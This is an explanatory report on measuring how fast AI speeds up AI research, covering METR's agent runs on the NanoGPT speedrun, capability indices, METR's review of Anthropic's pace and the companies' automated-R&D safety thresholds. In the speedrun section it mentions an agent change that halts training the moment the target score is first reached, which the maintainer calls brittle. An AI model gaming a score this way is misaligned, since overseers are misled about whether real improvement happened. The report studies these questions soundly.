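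This figure includes the failed ideas that took up most of the contributors' time, but it leaves out other work. One contributor said he had spent about 500 more hours over the year thinking and talking about the contest. Spread across his 18 records, that is 28 hours each, which would more than double the interview average of 24 hours per record. The figure also omits the work behind the research papers that contributors borrowed from, and the contributors' computing costs, which were small at $3,000 to $4,000 per person for all their records.

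METR ran six AI models as agents, starting from the record set in March 2026. Each had 32 GPUs and could spend up to about $10,000 over five days. Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. The human contributors had usually worked on a single GPU and used more only for final tests. METR blames the high experiment costs on its own setup, which kept all 32 GPUs available throughout and encouraged wasteful experiments. It expects a better setup to cut costs without changing the horizons much, because the agents stopped finding improvements long before they ran out of money.

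When METR reran each apparent improvement more than 40 times, some of the gains vanished because they had come from lucky runs, as in InnovationEval. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had found no real improvements, and their horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons from $600 to $3,300.

METR then asked the speedrun's maintainer which of the two best models' changes were fit to use. He would have rejected some as brittle, such as a change by Opus 4.8 that stopped training as soon as the model first reached the target score. He called most of the agents' work "fiddling with knobs", though he liked GPT-5.5's overhaul of how the program loads its data.

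| | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expenditure horizon | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| Improvement after re-testing | about 1.5% | about 1% |
| Share the maintainer would accept | about 60% | about 50% |
| Improvement fit to use | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Cost of the same improvement by people | $2,250 | $1,250 |

If each run spent the full $10,000, the cost gain was only 0.23 for Opus 4.8 and 0.13 for GPT-5.5. Stopping earlier would have given a better return, but it would have been hard to know when to stop because the scores visible during the run included gains that later disappeared.

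The horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human cost:

| Human labor per 1% improvement | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR calls its estimate of human cost highly uncertain, and the uncounted thinking time suggests the estimate is too low. A higher one would lengthen the horizons. METR also lists other caveats, which could bias the results in different directions. The starting record already included some improvements by agents, so fewer easy ones may have been left. If developers had trained their models on the speedrun, the models could have done better on it than they would on new problems. METR discarded an earlier set of runs that started from a 2024 record because at least some models remembered later records. The method also covers only agents working alone on problems with a clear score.

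Comparing costs also assumes that an AI company can hire more researchers at the going rate. Good researchers are scarce, and a company that can't hire another one may reasonably spend $10,000 on an agent to get an improvement that would have cost $2,250 in wages. This is especially true if the improvement applies to a large training run, since even a 0.9% improvement on a $100 million run is worth $900,000.

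Newer models have since replaced the ones tested here. Horizons are probably longer now, given how well public models did on the optimization tasks that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November. But improving code that experts have spent two years optimizing is harder than winning on a new task. If agents beat people at every budget, the two lines will never cross and the horizon will be undefined. METR suggests that if this happened throughout frontier AI research, it would count as automated AI R&D by many definitions.

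### Whether agents are becoming more expensive

Tokens could matter to the money formula if agents come to cost more than a few percent of what people do. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) that this might happen. He divided the cost of an agent's attempt at a task by the hours a person would need for it. If this hourly cost stays constant as time horizons grow, agents remain as competitive as they were. If it rises, the longest horizons show what agents can do without showing what is affordable, which Ord compares to Formula 1 racing.

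Ord took his figures from a METR chart of how each model's time horizon grows with spending. For each model he found the "sweet spot", the task length at which its hourly cost is lowest. He also marked a saturation point, past which a 10% increase in spending lengthens the horizon by less than 1%.

| | Lowest hourly cost, or cost on shorter tasks | Hourly cost on its longest tasks |
|---|---|---|
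| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13 (45-minute tasks) | $120 (two-hour tasks) |
| o3 | $40 | $350 (90-minute tasks) |
| Human software engineer | $120 | about the same |

The cost figures support both sides of the dispute. At its cheapest, Grok 4 cost 0.3% as much as a person, and GPT-5 cost 11% as much on 45-minute tasks. But a two-hour task cost GPT-5 about $240, roughly 25 times as much as a 45-minute task. These prices are per attempt, and a model fails half its attempts at tasks as long as its time horizon. Counting those failures, GPT-5 cost $240 per hour of successful work on the two-hour task, twice the human rate.

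Ord found that models with longer horizons had higher hourly costs, both at their sweet spots and at their saturation points. He calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. The evidence for a rise over time is somewhat weaker than that, because he had only a handful of models and did not plot their costs against their release dates. He also suspected that the chart overstated the prices of OpenAI's models, perhaps by several times, and those models had the highest costs.

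The NanoGPT runs support part of Ord's argument. Older models stopped finding improvements after spending very little, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 kept finding them into the thousands of dollars. Their gains were roughly the same for each doubling of the budget, so each new gain cost about twice as much as the last. The best results therefore cost more than they used to. But the newer models were also much better value for money, since GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 found nothing at any price. Ord himself expects prices to fall some time after a model first reaches a given horizon, so the cost of the best available performance can rise while the cost of last year's performance falls.

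OpenAI's spending figures can't show whether Ord's claim is right, because researchers who delegate more work will spend more even if each task gets cheaper. To test the claim, a company would have to publish what its agents cost per completed task of a given length, including the cost of failed attempts, for each new model.

Token prices are also only part of the cost. In the worked example, 40 minutes of instructing and review cost $100, or $33 for each hour of the task, which is more than 80 times Grok 4's hourly cost at its sweet spot. Even with free tokens, the task would still cost 76% as much as doing it by hand, so making the agent more reliable or its work easier to check would save far more than cutting its price.

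## Acceleration of overall AI progress, and how much of it is due to AI

AI speeds up AI research only if better models arrive sooner than they otherwise would. Evaluators can measure how quickly a company's models improve instead of adding up the time agents save and lose. This measure already includes the overheads, since time spent repairing an agent's code delays the next model. But models can improve faster for many reasons, such as a larger budget or a new training method, and the rate of improvement alone doesn't show the cause.

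### Measuring how good a model is

Benchmarks wear out. Early models score close to zero, the best models score close to 100% a few years later, and the test measures progress only in between. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining many benchmarks, 37 of them in spring 2026 according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Epoch AI gives every model an ability and every benchmark a difficulty, then finds the values that best fit all the scores, using a curve much like the one METR uses for time horizons:

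expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Here a measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The fit can place two models on one scale even if they were never run on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks. Epoch AI sets the units by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 150. On this scale, GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026.

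Evaluators can also measure how much computing power it takes to reach a given score, or compare the scores of models trained with similar computing power. Meta's Llama 3-8B came out nine months after Llama 2-70B and took roughly the same computing power to train, because it has about a ninth as many parameters but Meta trained it on more than seven times as much text. The newer model scores almost three points higher on ECI, which suggests that the methods had improved, although the uncertainty intervals overlap. Comparisons like this separate the effect of better methods from that of more computing power. They are hard to make for the newest models, because companies rarely publish their training compute and nobody has yet reached the same score with less of it.

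Pretraining loss doesn't need a test at all. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a text, and its loss is

loss = −average of ln(probability the model gave to each correct token)

Researchers often quote perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 3 means the model is about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has stayed useful while many benchmarks became obsolete. But Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. Lorica gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Models without reasoning training improve by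 6 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so at that pace the gap would represent more than three and a half years of progress that the loss didn't reflect.

### What a steeper slope means

The units of a capability index are partly a modeling choice, and some of these choices don't affect whether progress seems to speed up. Anthropic has its own version of ECI, called AECI, which uses different benchmarks. Todd reports that Anthropic mistakenly scored a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, while Epoch AI puts it at 134. If Anthropic kept GPT-5 at 150, it stretched a gap of about 16 points to 20, so AECI would rise 27% faster than it should. But the stretch would apply equally to every year, so if yearly progress doubled on the correct scale, it would also double on the stretched one.

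Stretching one part of the scale more than another does affect whether progress appears to accelerate. Suppose three models released a year apart score 130, 140 and 160, so the gain doubles in the second year. Rescaling the index could change the scores to 130, 140 and 150, which would keep the ranking the same but remove the acceleration.

The formula for ECI limits this freedom by assuming that equal gains in ability multiply a model's odds of success by the same factor. Going from 50% to 67% on a benchmark roughly doubles the odds, from 1:1 to 2:1, as does going from 98% to 99%, from 49:1 to 99:1. One percentage point near the top therefore counts for about as much as 17 in the middle, and a few mistakes in the answer key could account for that one-point gain. The newest models are near the top of most benchmarks, so their scores depend heavily on a few hard tests and on what the analyst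 assumes about how difficulty is distributed.

Time horizons give a rough idea of what index points mean. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) notes that a steady rise in the index corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons. If the index starts rising twice as fast, time horizons should take half as long to double. The doubling time METR measures has roughly halved since 2025, though METR changed its tasks in between.

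### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

For its assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026, METR had far more access than outsiders usually get. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

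Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models but didn't ask to try the models. To put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones, METR dated each one from when most Anthropic employees could start using it. It then compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace ÷ earlier pace |
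|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| AECI, other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| A leading indicator in the private version of Anthropic's August risk report | 1.97 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |

The overall judgment covers only well-specified tasks, and not everyone on METR's team agreed with it. A ratio of 1.9 means that Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old pace.

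The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty. Brinsa notes that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR said most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The published benchmark scores are therefore consistent with anything from a slight acceleration to nearly a tripling.

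METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look too fast. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check. Anthropic's scores rose about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then 22 points a year until Fable 5 in June 2026, or 1.7 times as fast. If the second period ends six weeks later with Opus 5, which scored slightly lower than Fable 5, the gain is 18 points a year and the ratio falls to 1.4. The ratio also depends on the starting point. METR warns that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, and Anthropic gained only five points on Epoch AI's scores in the seven months before Sonnet 4.5.

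Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing material. Anthropic told METR the purpose was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, since a competitor could learn a lot from a list of what had sped up Anthropic's training. But readers have to trust METR that the hidden evidence supports a figure near 2, because the published scores would fit 1.4 nearly as well. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

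METR disclosed two other facts that affect how much to trust its findings. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Partway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how the company divided its computing power between safety and improving capabilities.

### Could one jump explain it?

In spring 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored far above the company's earlier models. Todd calculated that this amounted to about six months of progress on AECI in two months. A single jump like that can look like a lasting acceleration. dprkay puts the recent AECI trend at about 29 points a year, which implies a rate of about 15 before October 2025. But the index would also have gained 29 points in a year if the old pace had continued and one exceptional model had added 14 points. Only later scores could show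 which had happened, because the pace would return to 15 after a one-time jump but stay at 29 if the acceleration lasted.

There were good reasons to suspect a one-time jump. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessors, which suggested to Todd that it was about five times as large. A company can make one increase that large in training compute, but it can't repeat it every few months. Todd thought that such an increase, or a chance result combined with Anthropic catching up, was more likely than a large boost from AI. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considers the same explanation and quotes Anthropic as crediting the gains to human research rather than AI assistance.

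The unreleased models are the best evidence that progress did not just jump once. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the newer internal models stay on the steeper line, whereas the public models could fit a one-time jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old pace. Adding recent models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9, but a one-time jump should have made the estimate fall over time.

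A jump may still account for part of the increase. dprkay had an AI model redraw METR's published graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old pace, fits quite well. Starting the faster growth ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to allow time for it to affect research, gives 1.69 times. The long-term pace could therefore be well below 1.9 without contradicting the data, though these fits rest on a handful of models with large error bars and don't show that a jump happened.

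METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, which makes it less likely that Mythos just came from a bigger training run. dprkay thinks METR may have meant only that training compute isn't doubling faster than before, in which case Mythos could still have come from a single larger run.

Anthropic's smaller Opus models don't settle the question either. By dprkay's reading, they have recently gained about 35 points a year on AECI, faster than the Mythos models. That pace can't last, because the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones. dprkay suggests that Anthropic may be using Mythos to train the Opus models. If so, some of their growth is a delayed effect of the same jump.

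### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guesses that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. This doesn't mean that AI does 80% of the research, or that progress would be 80% slower without it. If r is the recent pace divided by the earlier pace, and a is the share of the increase due to AI, then

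net speedup = r ÷ (1 + (1 − a) × (r − 1))

The denominator is the pace Anthropic would have reached without the additional help from AI. With r at 1.9 and a at 0.8, that pace is 1.18, so the additional help makes progress about 1.6 times as fast.

| Recent pace ÷ earlier pace | AI causes 50% of the increase | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.13 | 1.23 | 1.30 |
| 1.4 | 1.17 | 1.30 | 1.40 |
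| 1.9 | 1.31 | 1.61 | 1.90 |
| 3.0 | 1.50 | 2.14 | 3.00 |

These figures leave out whatever AI was already contributing before October 2025. Researchers had coding assistants then, so the speedup compared with no AI at all is somewhat larger.

Estimates that start from individual researchers have been lower. *My picture of the present in AI*, an earlier analysis from 2026, put the speedup at 1.6 for engineering but only 1.15 to 1.2 for overall progress, because engineering is just one of the inputs. AI improved considerably between that estimate and October, so the two estimates don't necessarily conflict. But by the formulas for equal inputs, a net speedup of 1.6 in overall progress would require a labor uplift of nearly 4, much more than the same analysis allowed.

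The interviews help explain how AI could speed up progress without doing research on its own. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers described "signs of life". Trying more ideas could plausibly speed up progress, but more experiments don't always lead to more discoveries, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI.

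Other inputs can explain an acceleration only if they grew faster than before. If Anthropic had always increased its research staff by 50% a year, the effect of that hiring would already be part of its earlier pace. Two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring, and one thought it was probably the biggest cause. dprkay guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2 each year, but this doesn't show whether hiring has accelerated.

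Computing power for experiments is harder to rule out as a cause. METR's finding covers the computing power used to train models, while Tadepalli has argued that computing power for research explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. Research computing power and AI each make the other more useful, so when both grow at once, even complete data can't give a single correct percentage for each one's share. METR's report redacts another possible cause. According to dprkay, one Anthropic researcher's favored interpretation was a "[redacted non-AI factor]".

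A change in training methods, rather than AI assistance, could plausibly explain the acceleration. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem in text before answering, and companies train them with a lot of reinforcement learning. In a November 2026 comment in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 acceleration came almost entirely from OpenAI. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled about a year later. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Anthropic's later acceleration may also have come from reinforcement learning.

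Epoch AI's scores fit this theory only partly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model Anthropic released in February 2025, scored more than seven points above the company's model from four months earlier, but Anthropic's progress then slowed until the autumn. So adopting reasoning wasn't enough to produce the faster pace, though a large increase in reinforcement learning later in 2025 might have been. This is compatible with METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. The disagreement is over what kept progress fast a year later. OpenAI's experience shows that a change of method can keep progress fast for a long time without AI doing much of the research, so the length of Anthropic's acceleration doesn't by itself show that AI caused it.

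The timing of a break doesn't identify its cause very precisely, either. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the earlier acceleration, of about 90%, to April 2024, five months before the release of its likely cause, the first reasoning models. If a fitted break can be five months off, the apparent start of Anthropic's acceleration in October 2025 can't show which new tool or method caused it.

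METR's 80% is therefore best treated as an informed opinion. METR saw evidence that would help separate these causes, such as internal estimates of algorithmic progress, but readers can't check how much it helped. It is easier to believe that AI contributed to the acceleration than to believe the specific number, since researchers say AI saves them work and the acceleration continued as the tools improved.

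### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of its own code that the models hadn't seen. METR fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out an unreleased internal model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. If the loss uses natural logarithms, the probability a model typically gave the correct token rose by about 2% a year in the earlier period and 17% a year in the later one. The usual scaling laws would predict a slowdown, because each doubling of training compute lowers the loss by less than the one before.

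The ratio is large partly because loss had been falling so slowly before. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved a lot over that time, from 126 to 153 on Epoch AI's index, but mostly through later stages of training. If loss had instead fallen by 0.05 a year, the same recent decline would count as a threefold acceleration.

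gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives an explanation that doesn't require AI to have sped up research. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, according to gw, and then fixed the problem. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research coming together. OpenAI could then also use computing power that had built up in the meantime. gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

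A backlog could explain much of the change. At METR's fitted rates, loss fell by about 0.07 in the three years before February 2026 and by about 0.12 in the following nine months, a roughly sevenfold increase in the annual rate. Averaged over the whole period, the decline is 0.05 a year, about twice the earlier rate. If OpenAI was mainly catching up, the decline should slow once it has applied the old ideas and used the spare computing power, whereas it should stay steep for longer if AI is speeding up pretraining research. Nine months is too short to tell, but the backlog explanation is strong enough that the sevenfold figure shouldn't be read as a sevenfold speedup in research.

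OpenAI's rate of progress on capability indices has changed much less. On Epoch AI's index, its standard models gained about 11 points a year from o1 in December 2024 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. From then to GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, they gained about 13 points a year, a quarter faster. Given the uncertainty in Sol's score alone, the later rate could be anywhere from 9 to 19 points a year. METR's index, MCI, also shows no break matching the one in OpenAI's loss, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

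METR researchers proposed a possible explanation in a December 5 note, which METR had reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports. Models differ in how much they benefit from writing more tokens before they answer, which could affect an index but not pretraining loss. If newer models benefit less, their better pretraining might not raise their index scores as much as expected.

The loss data may also contain errors. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI says the set of unseen code is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve, but points out that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o in 2024 and may not have corrected its published figures for the change. Such an error could make the earlier decline look too slow or too fast, but it couldn't produce a steeper decline two years later.

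Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. Comparing the two companies' losses directly would be misleading, because they depend on the text each company tests on and how it divides that text into tokens. A company's progress relative to its own earlier models is easier to interpret, and would remain so even if companies agreed to use perplexity to set limits on AI.

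### Gains that benchmarks miss or show late

Most of the evidence covers tasks with clear answers. METR says the link between faster progress on these tasks and broader real-world ability is uncertain. Models may also improve fastest on whatever companies train them for. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, three of four measures sped up around the time reasoning models appeared, but an index based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark kept rising at the same rate. That benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. Kinniment and colleagues found that models do less well at choosing research directions and judging results than at work that programs can check. If AI mostly speeds up the checkable work, AECI will overstate the acceleration in the rest.

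Benchmarks that models have nearly solved can instead hide an acceleration, and METR notes that Anthropic's tests are increasingly saturated. Developers respond by writing harder tests aimed at what current models can't do, but dprkay suspects that adjusting the difficulty this way could make progress look like a straight line whatever its real pace.

The index also lags behind research, because a discovery affects scores only after a company has built it into a finished model. dprkay guesses that improvements to pretraining take three to six months longer to appear than improvements to later training. Researchers also need time to learn how to use a new model well. The AECI scores of October 2026 therefore mostly reflect help from AI models that were available in the spring or early summer. At METR's current doubling rate, time horizons roughly triple in six months, so researchers could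 be getting much more help from AI by the time the index shows the effect of the older models. Similarly, if security restrictions in July and August slowed research at OpenAI, the effect might not appear in its models until the following winter.

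## Thresholds that AI companies have set, and who declares them met

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety policy listing levels of AI R&D automation that call for stronger precautions. Each company itself decides whether a level has been reached, which requires turning uncertain measurements of acceleration into a yes or a no.

### What the thresholds require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, gives two ways to cross the threshold. One is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of what people cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which requires that

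pace observed or expected ≥ 2 × the faster of A and B

Pace here means the rate at which overall AI capabilities improve. A is the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. B is the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

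OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them an excellent mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework has one level for AI that substantially accelerates AI progress and another for AI that can do the work of any Google team trying to improve AI.

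| Threshold | Quantity | Boundary | Baseline | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacement | Ability to do all its researchers' and engineers' work | Cost within a factor of five | Its own staff | Not stated |
| Anthropic, acceleration | Pace of overall AI capabilities | All sources of progress, with AI plausibly behind much of the increase | The faster of A and B | Three model generations for B, not stated for the new pace |
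| OpenAI, High | Help given to each researcher | No costs mentioned | The same researchers in 2024 | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Critical | Research ability, or time to produce a new generation | Calendar time | 2024 | Several months, for the time measure |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Pace of AI progress | No costs mentioned | Historical rates | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Ability to do any such team's work | All costs, roughly equal to people's | The human team | Not stated |

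Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds are far apart. If software accounts for two thirds of progress and discovery depends equally on labor and experiment compute, doubling the overall pace requires a labor uplift of about 6, while going five times as fast requires an uplift of about 49. Anthropic could therefore cross its acceleration threshold long before OpenAI reached "Critical" by its time measure, even if AI were helping both companies equally.

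OpenAI's time measure is the only one that requires the new pace to last, so a single jump like Mythos Preview would not count. Its 2024 baseline is easy to look up, but OpenAI has many more chips than it had then, so someone would still have to work out how much of any speedup the model caused.

In Anthropic's example of doubling the pace of progress, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each used to triple every year, for a combined gain of 9x. Doubling that pace means making two years of the old progress in one, a gain of 81x. If compute still only triples, efficiency has to improve 27x, three times as fast as before on a logarithmic scale. Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same thing and would take much less.

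### How Anthropic's wording changed

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, had no threshold for AI research. The company added one in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. One threshold was the ability to fully automate entry-level research, and the other was a dramatic acceleration in "effective scaling", the growth of effective compute. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 estimated that effective compute had grown about 35x a year from 2018 to 2024, so two years of progress in one year would mean growth of about 1,000x in that year.

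The current policy includes neither the entry-level threshold nor the 1,000x threshold, both of which were hard to check. The entry-level threshold referred to the familiar work of a junior researcher, but Anthropic's employees seem not to have agreed on what the survey question about it meant. The 1,000x threshold was precise and used a fixed historical period that a company couldn't reinterpret later, but estimates of yearly software progress alone differ by a factor of 25.

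In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and described the acceleration threshold as compressing two years of progress into one. The old policy had a binary trigger for stopping training, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, while the new one allowed more flexible responses. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". The change weakened the threshold as a safeguard, but it may have made honest reporting easier, since admitting to a crossing now has milder consequences for the company.

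Readers found the new wording unclear, and in April Anthropic published what it called a clearer definition. It described the update as minor, although in the changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold.

The July revision addressed the case where AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose new ideas have become so hard to find that progress would have fallen to half its old pace without AI, and AI exactly makes up the difference. The net speedup is 2, but models improve no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend might continue instead of accelerating. This makes the decision much easier, because if progress has not sped up, the threshold has not been met, and nobody has to estimate what would have happened without AI. But the threshold could also miss a large net speedup. In the example, progress would suddenly double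 if ideas stopped getting harder to find.

Anthropic made this change a week before the cutoff date for its next risk report. It isn't clear that the old wording would have led to a different verdict, but the timing shows why people object to companies editing their own thresholds. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds the new AI research wording harder to parse but fine. He expects that if a model technically crossed any threshold in a way that seemed harmless, a leading company would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He wants a much higher bar for changing a threshold when a model may be close to crossing it.

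The essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* defends revisions, arguing that readers should judge each one on its merits because AI changes fast and a two-year-old rule may be a bad one. This is a persuasive case for being able to fix mistakes, but it would be more persuasive if revised thresholds applied only to later models, so that a company couldn't change the test for a model it already had.

### OpenAI's research intern

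OpenAI's best-known milestone comes from a livestream in October 2025, not from its safety framework. The Information reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted there that AI could do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs and that the company might completely fail to achieve this.

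On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The definition specifies a kind of task and a rough length, but no success rate. A system that completed one three-day task in twenty could arguably qualify. The definition also doesn't limit what the work may cost or how often people may step in, and doesn't require the system to sustain its performance, so in the terms used here it describes a demonstration. OpenAI published a good deal of data with the announcement, including data on agent use, code, experiments and success rates, but didn't say which results showed it had reached the goal or what result would have shown it hadn't.

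The claim is probably still true. METR put the time horizon of public models in November at up to 27 hours, or about three and a half working days, at a 50% success rate on tasks with checkable answers. That is close to what OpenAI described, and it comes from outside the company. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, had already told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks.

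It is much less certain how much such an intern helps. In October, OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. The two papers that agents wrote on open-ended questions earlier in the year were clear rejections, though a human intern working alone for six days might well have done no better. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, questions how to interpret the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, which can sound like three extra researchers.

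Fortune (2026) called the announcement an unusually detailed picture of automation inside a leading AI company, and OpenAI deserves credit for naming a date eleven months ahead. But the announcement mentions OpenAI's own safety scale, the Preparedness Framework, only in connection with hacking, so readers can't tell how close OpenAI thinks the intern is to "High" for self-improvement.

The 2028 goal has the same weakness. OpenAI describes its automated researcher as one that can advance deep learning and alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, under human supervision. Today's agents arguably do some of that already. OpenAI still has more than a year to publish the tasks, success rate and costs that would count as meeting the goal.

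### Anthropic's factor of two

Anthropic published its risk report on August 14, 2026, covering its models up to July 15. In it, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported this as a belief that research wasn't moving twice as fast.

METR read a private version of the report that was less definite. In it, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, as Brinsa describes, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private version's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

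The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either. If Anthropic's central estimate of 1.97 had about the same relative error as METR's main estimate from benchmark scores, there would be about a 45% chance that the true factor was above 2. Anthropic suspected its figure was too high, which would lower that chance somewhat. The public sentence was a fair summary of the central estimate, but it gave the answer as "no" when the odds were close to even.

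The company's later statements moved toward saying that it had met the threshold, though not steadily. In late September, Mowshowitz notes, the system card for Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 or more. In early November, Anthropic filed a prospectus for selling shares to the public, in which it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold (quoted by Cotra). Investors can sue over risks that a prospectus leaves out, so Anthropic had more reason to mention a crossing that was only possible in the prospectus than in the risk report.

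METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) the same week. It agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which it called an early warning. With an early warning, a false alarm leads to some extra precautions, while a missed crossing could mean that the precautions come too late, so there is a good case for declaring a crossing when the odds are near even.

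Cotra went further, writing that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. She had read METR's public assessment, which put the company's recent progress at about twice its earlier pace. The policy's phrase "observe or expect" supports her view, because a company whose pace is near double and still rising should probably expect to pass double, even if it hasn't measured that yet.

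The difference between the two baselines weakens her case. METR compared recent progress with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas B is the fastest extended pace. If Anthropic's fastest run of three model generations in that period was 25% faster than the average, METR's factor of 2 would fall to 1.6 when measured against B.

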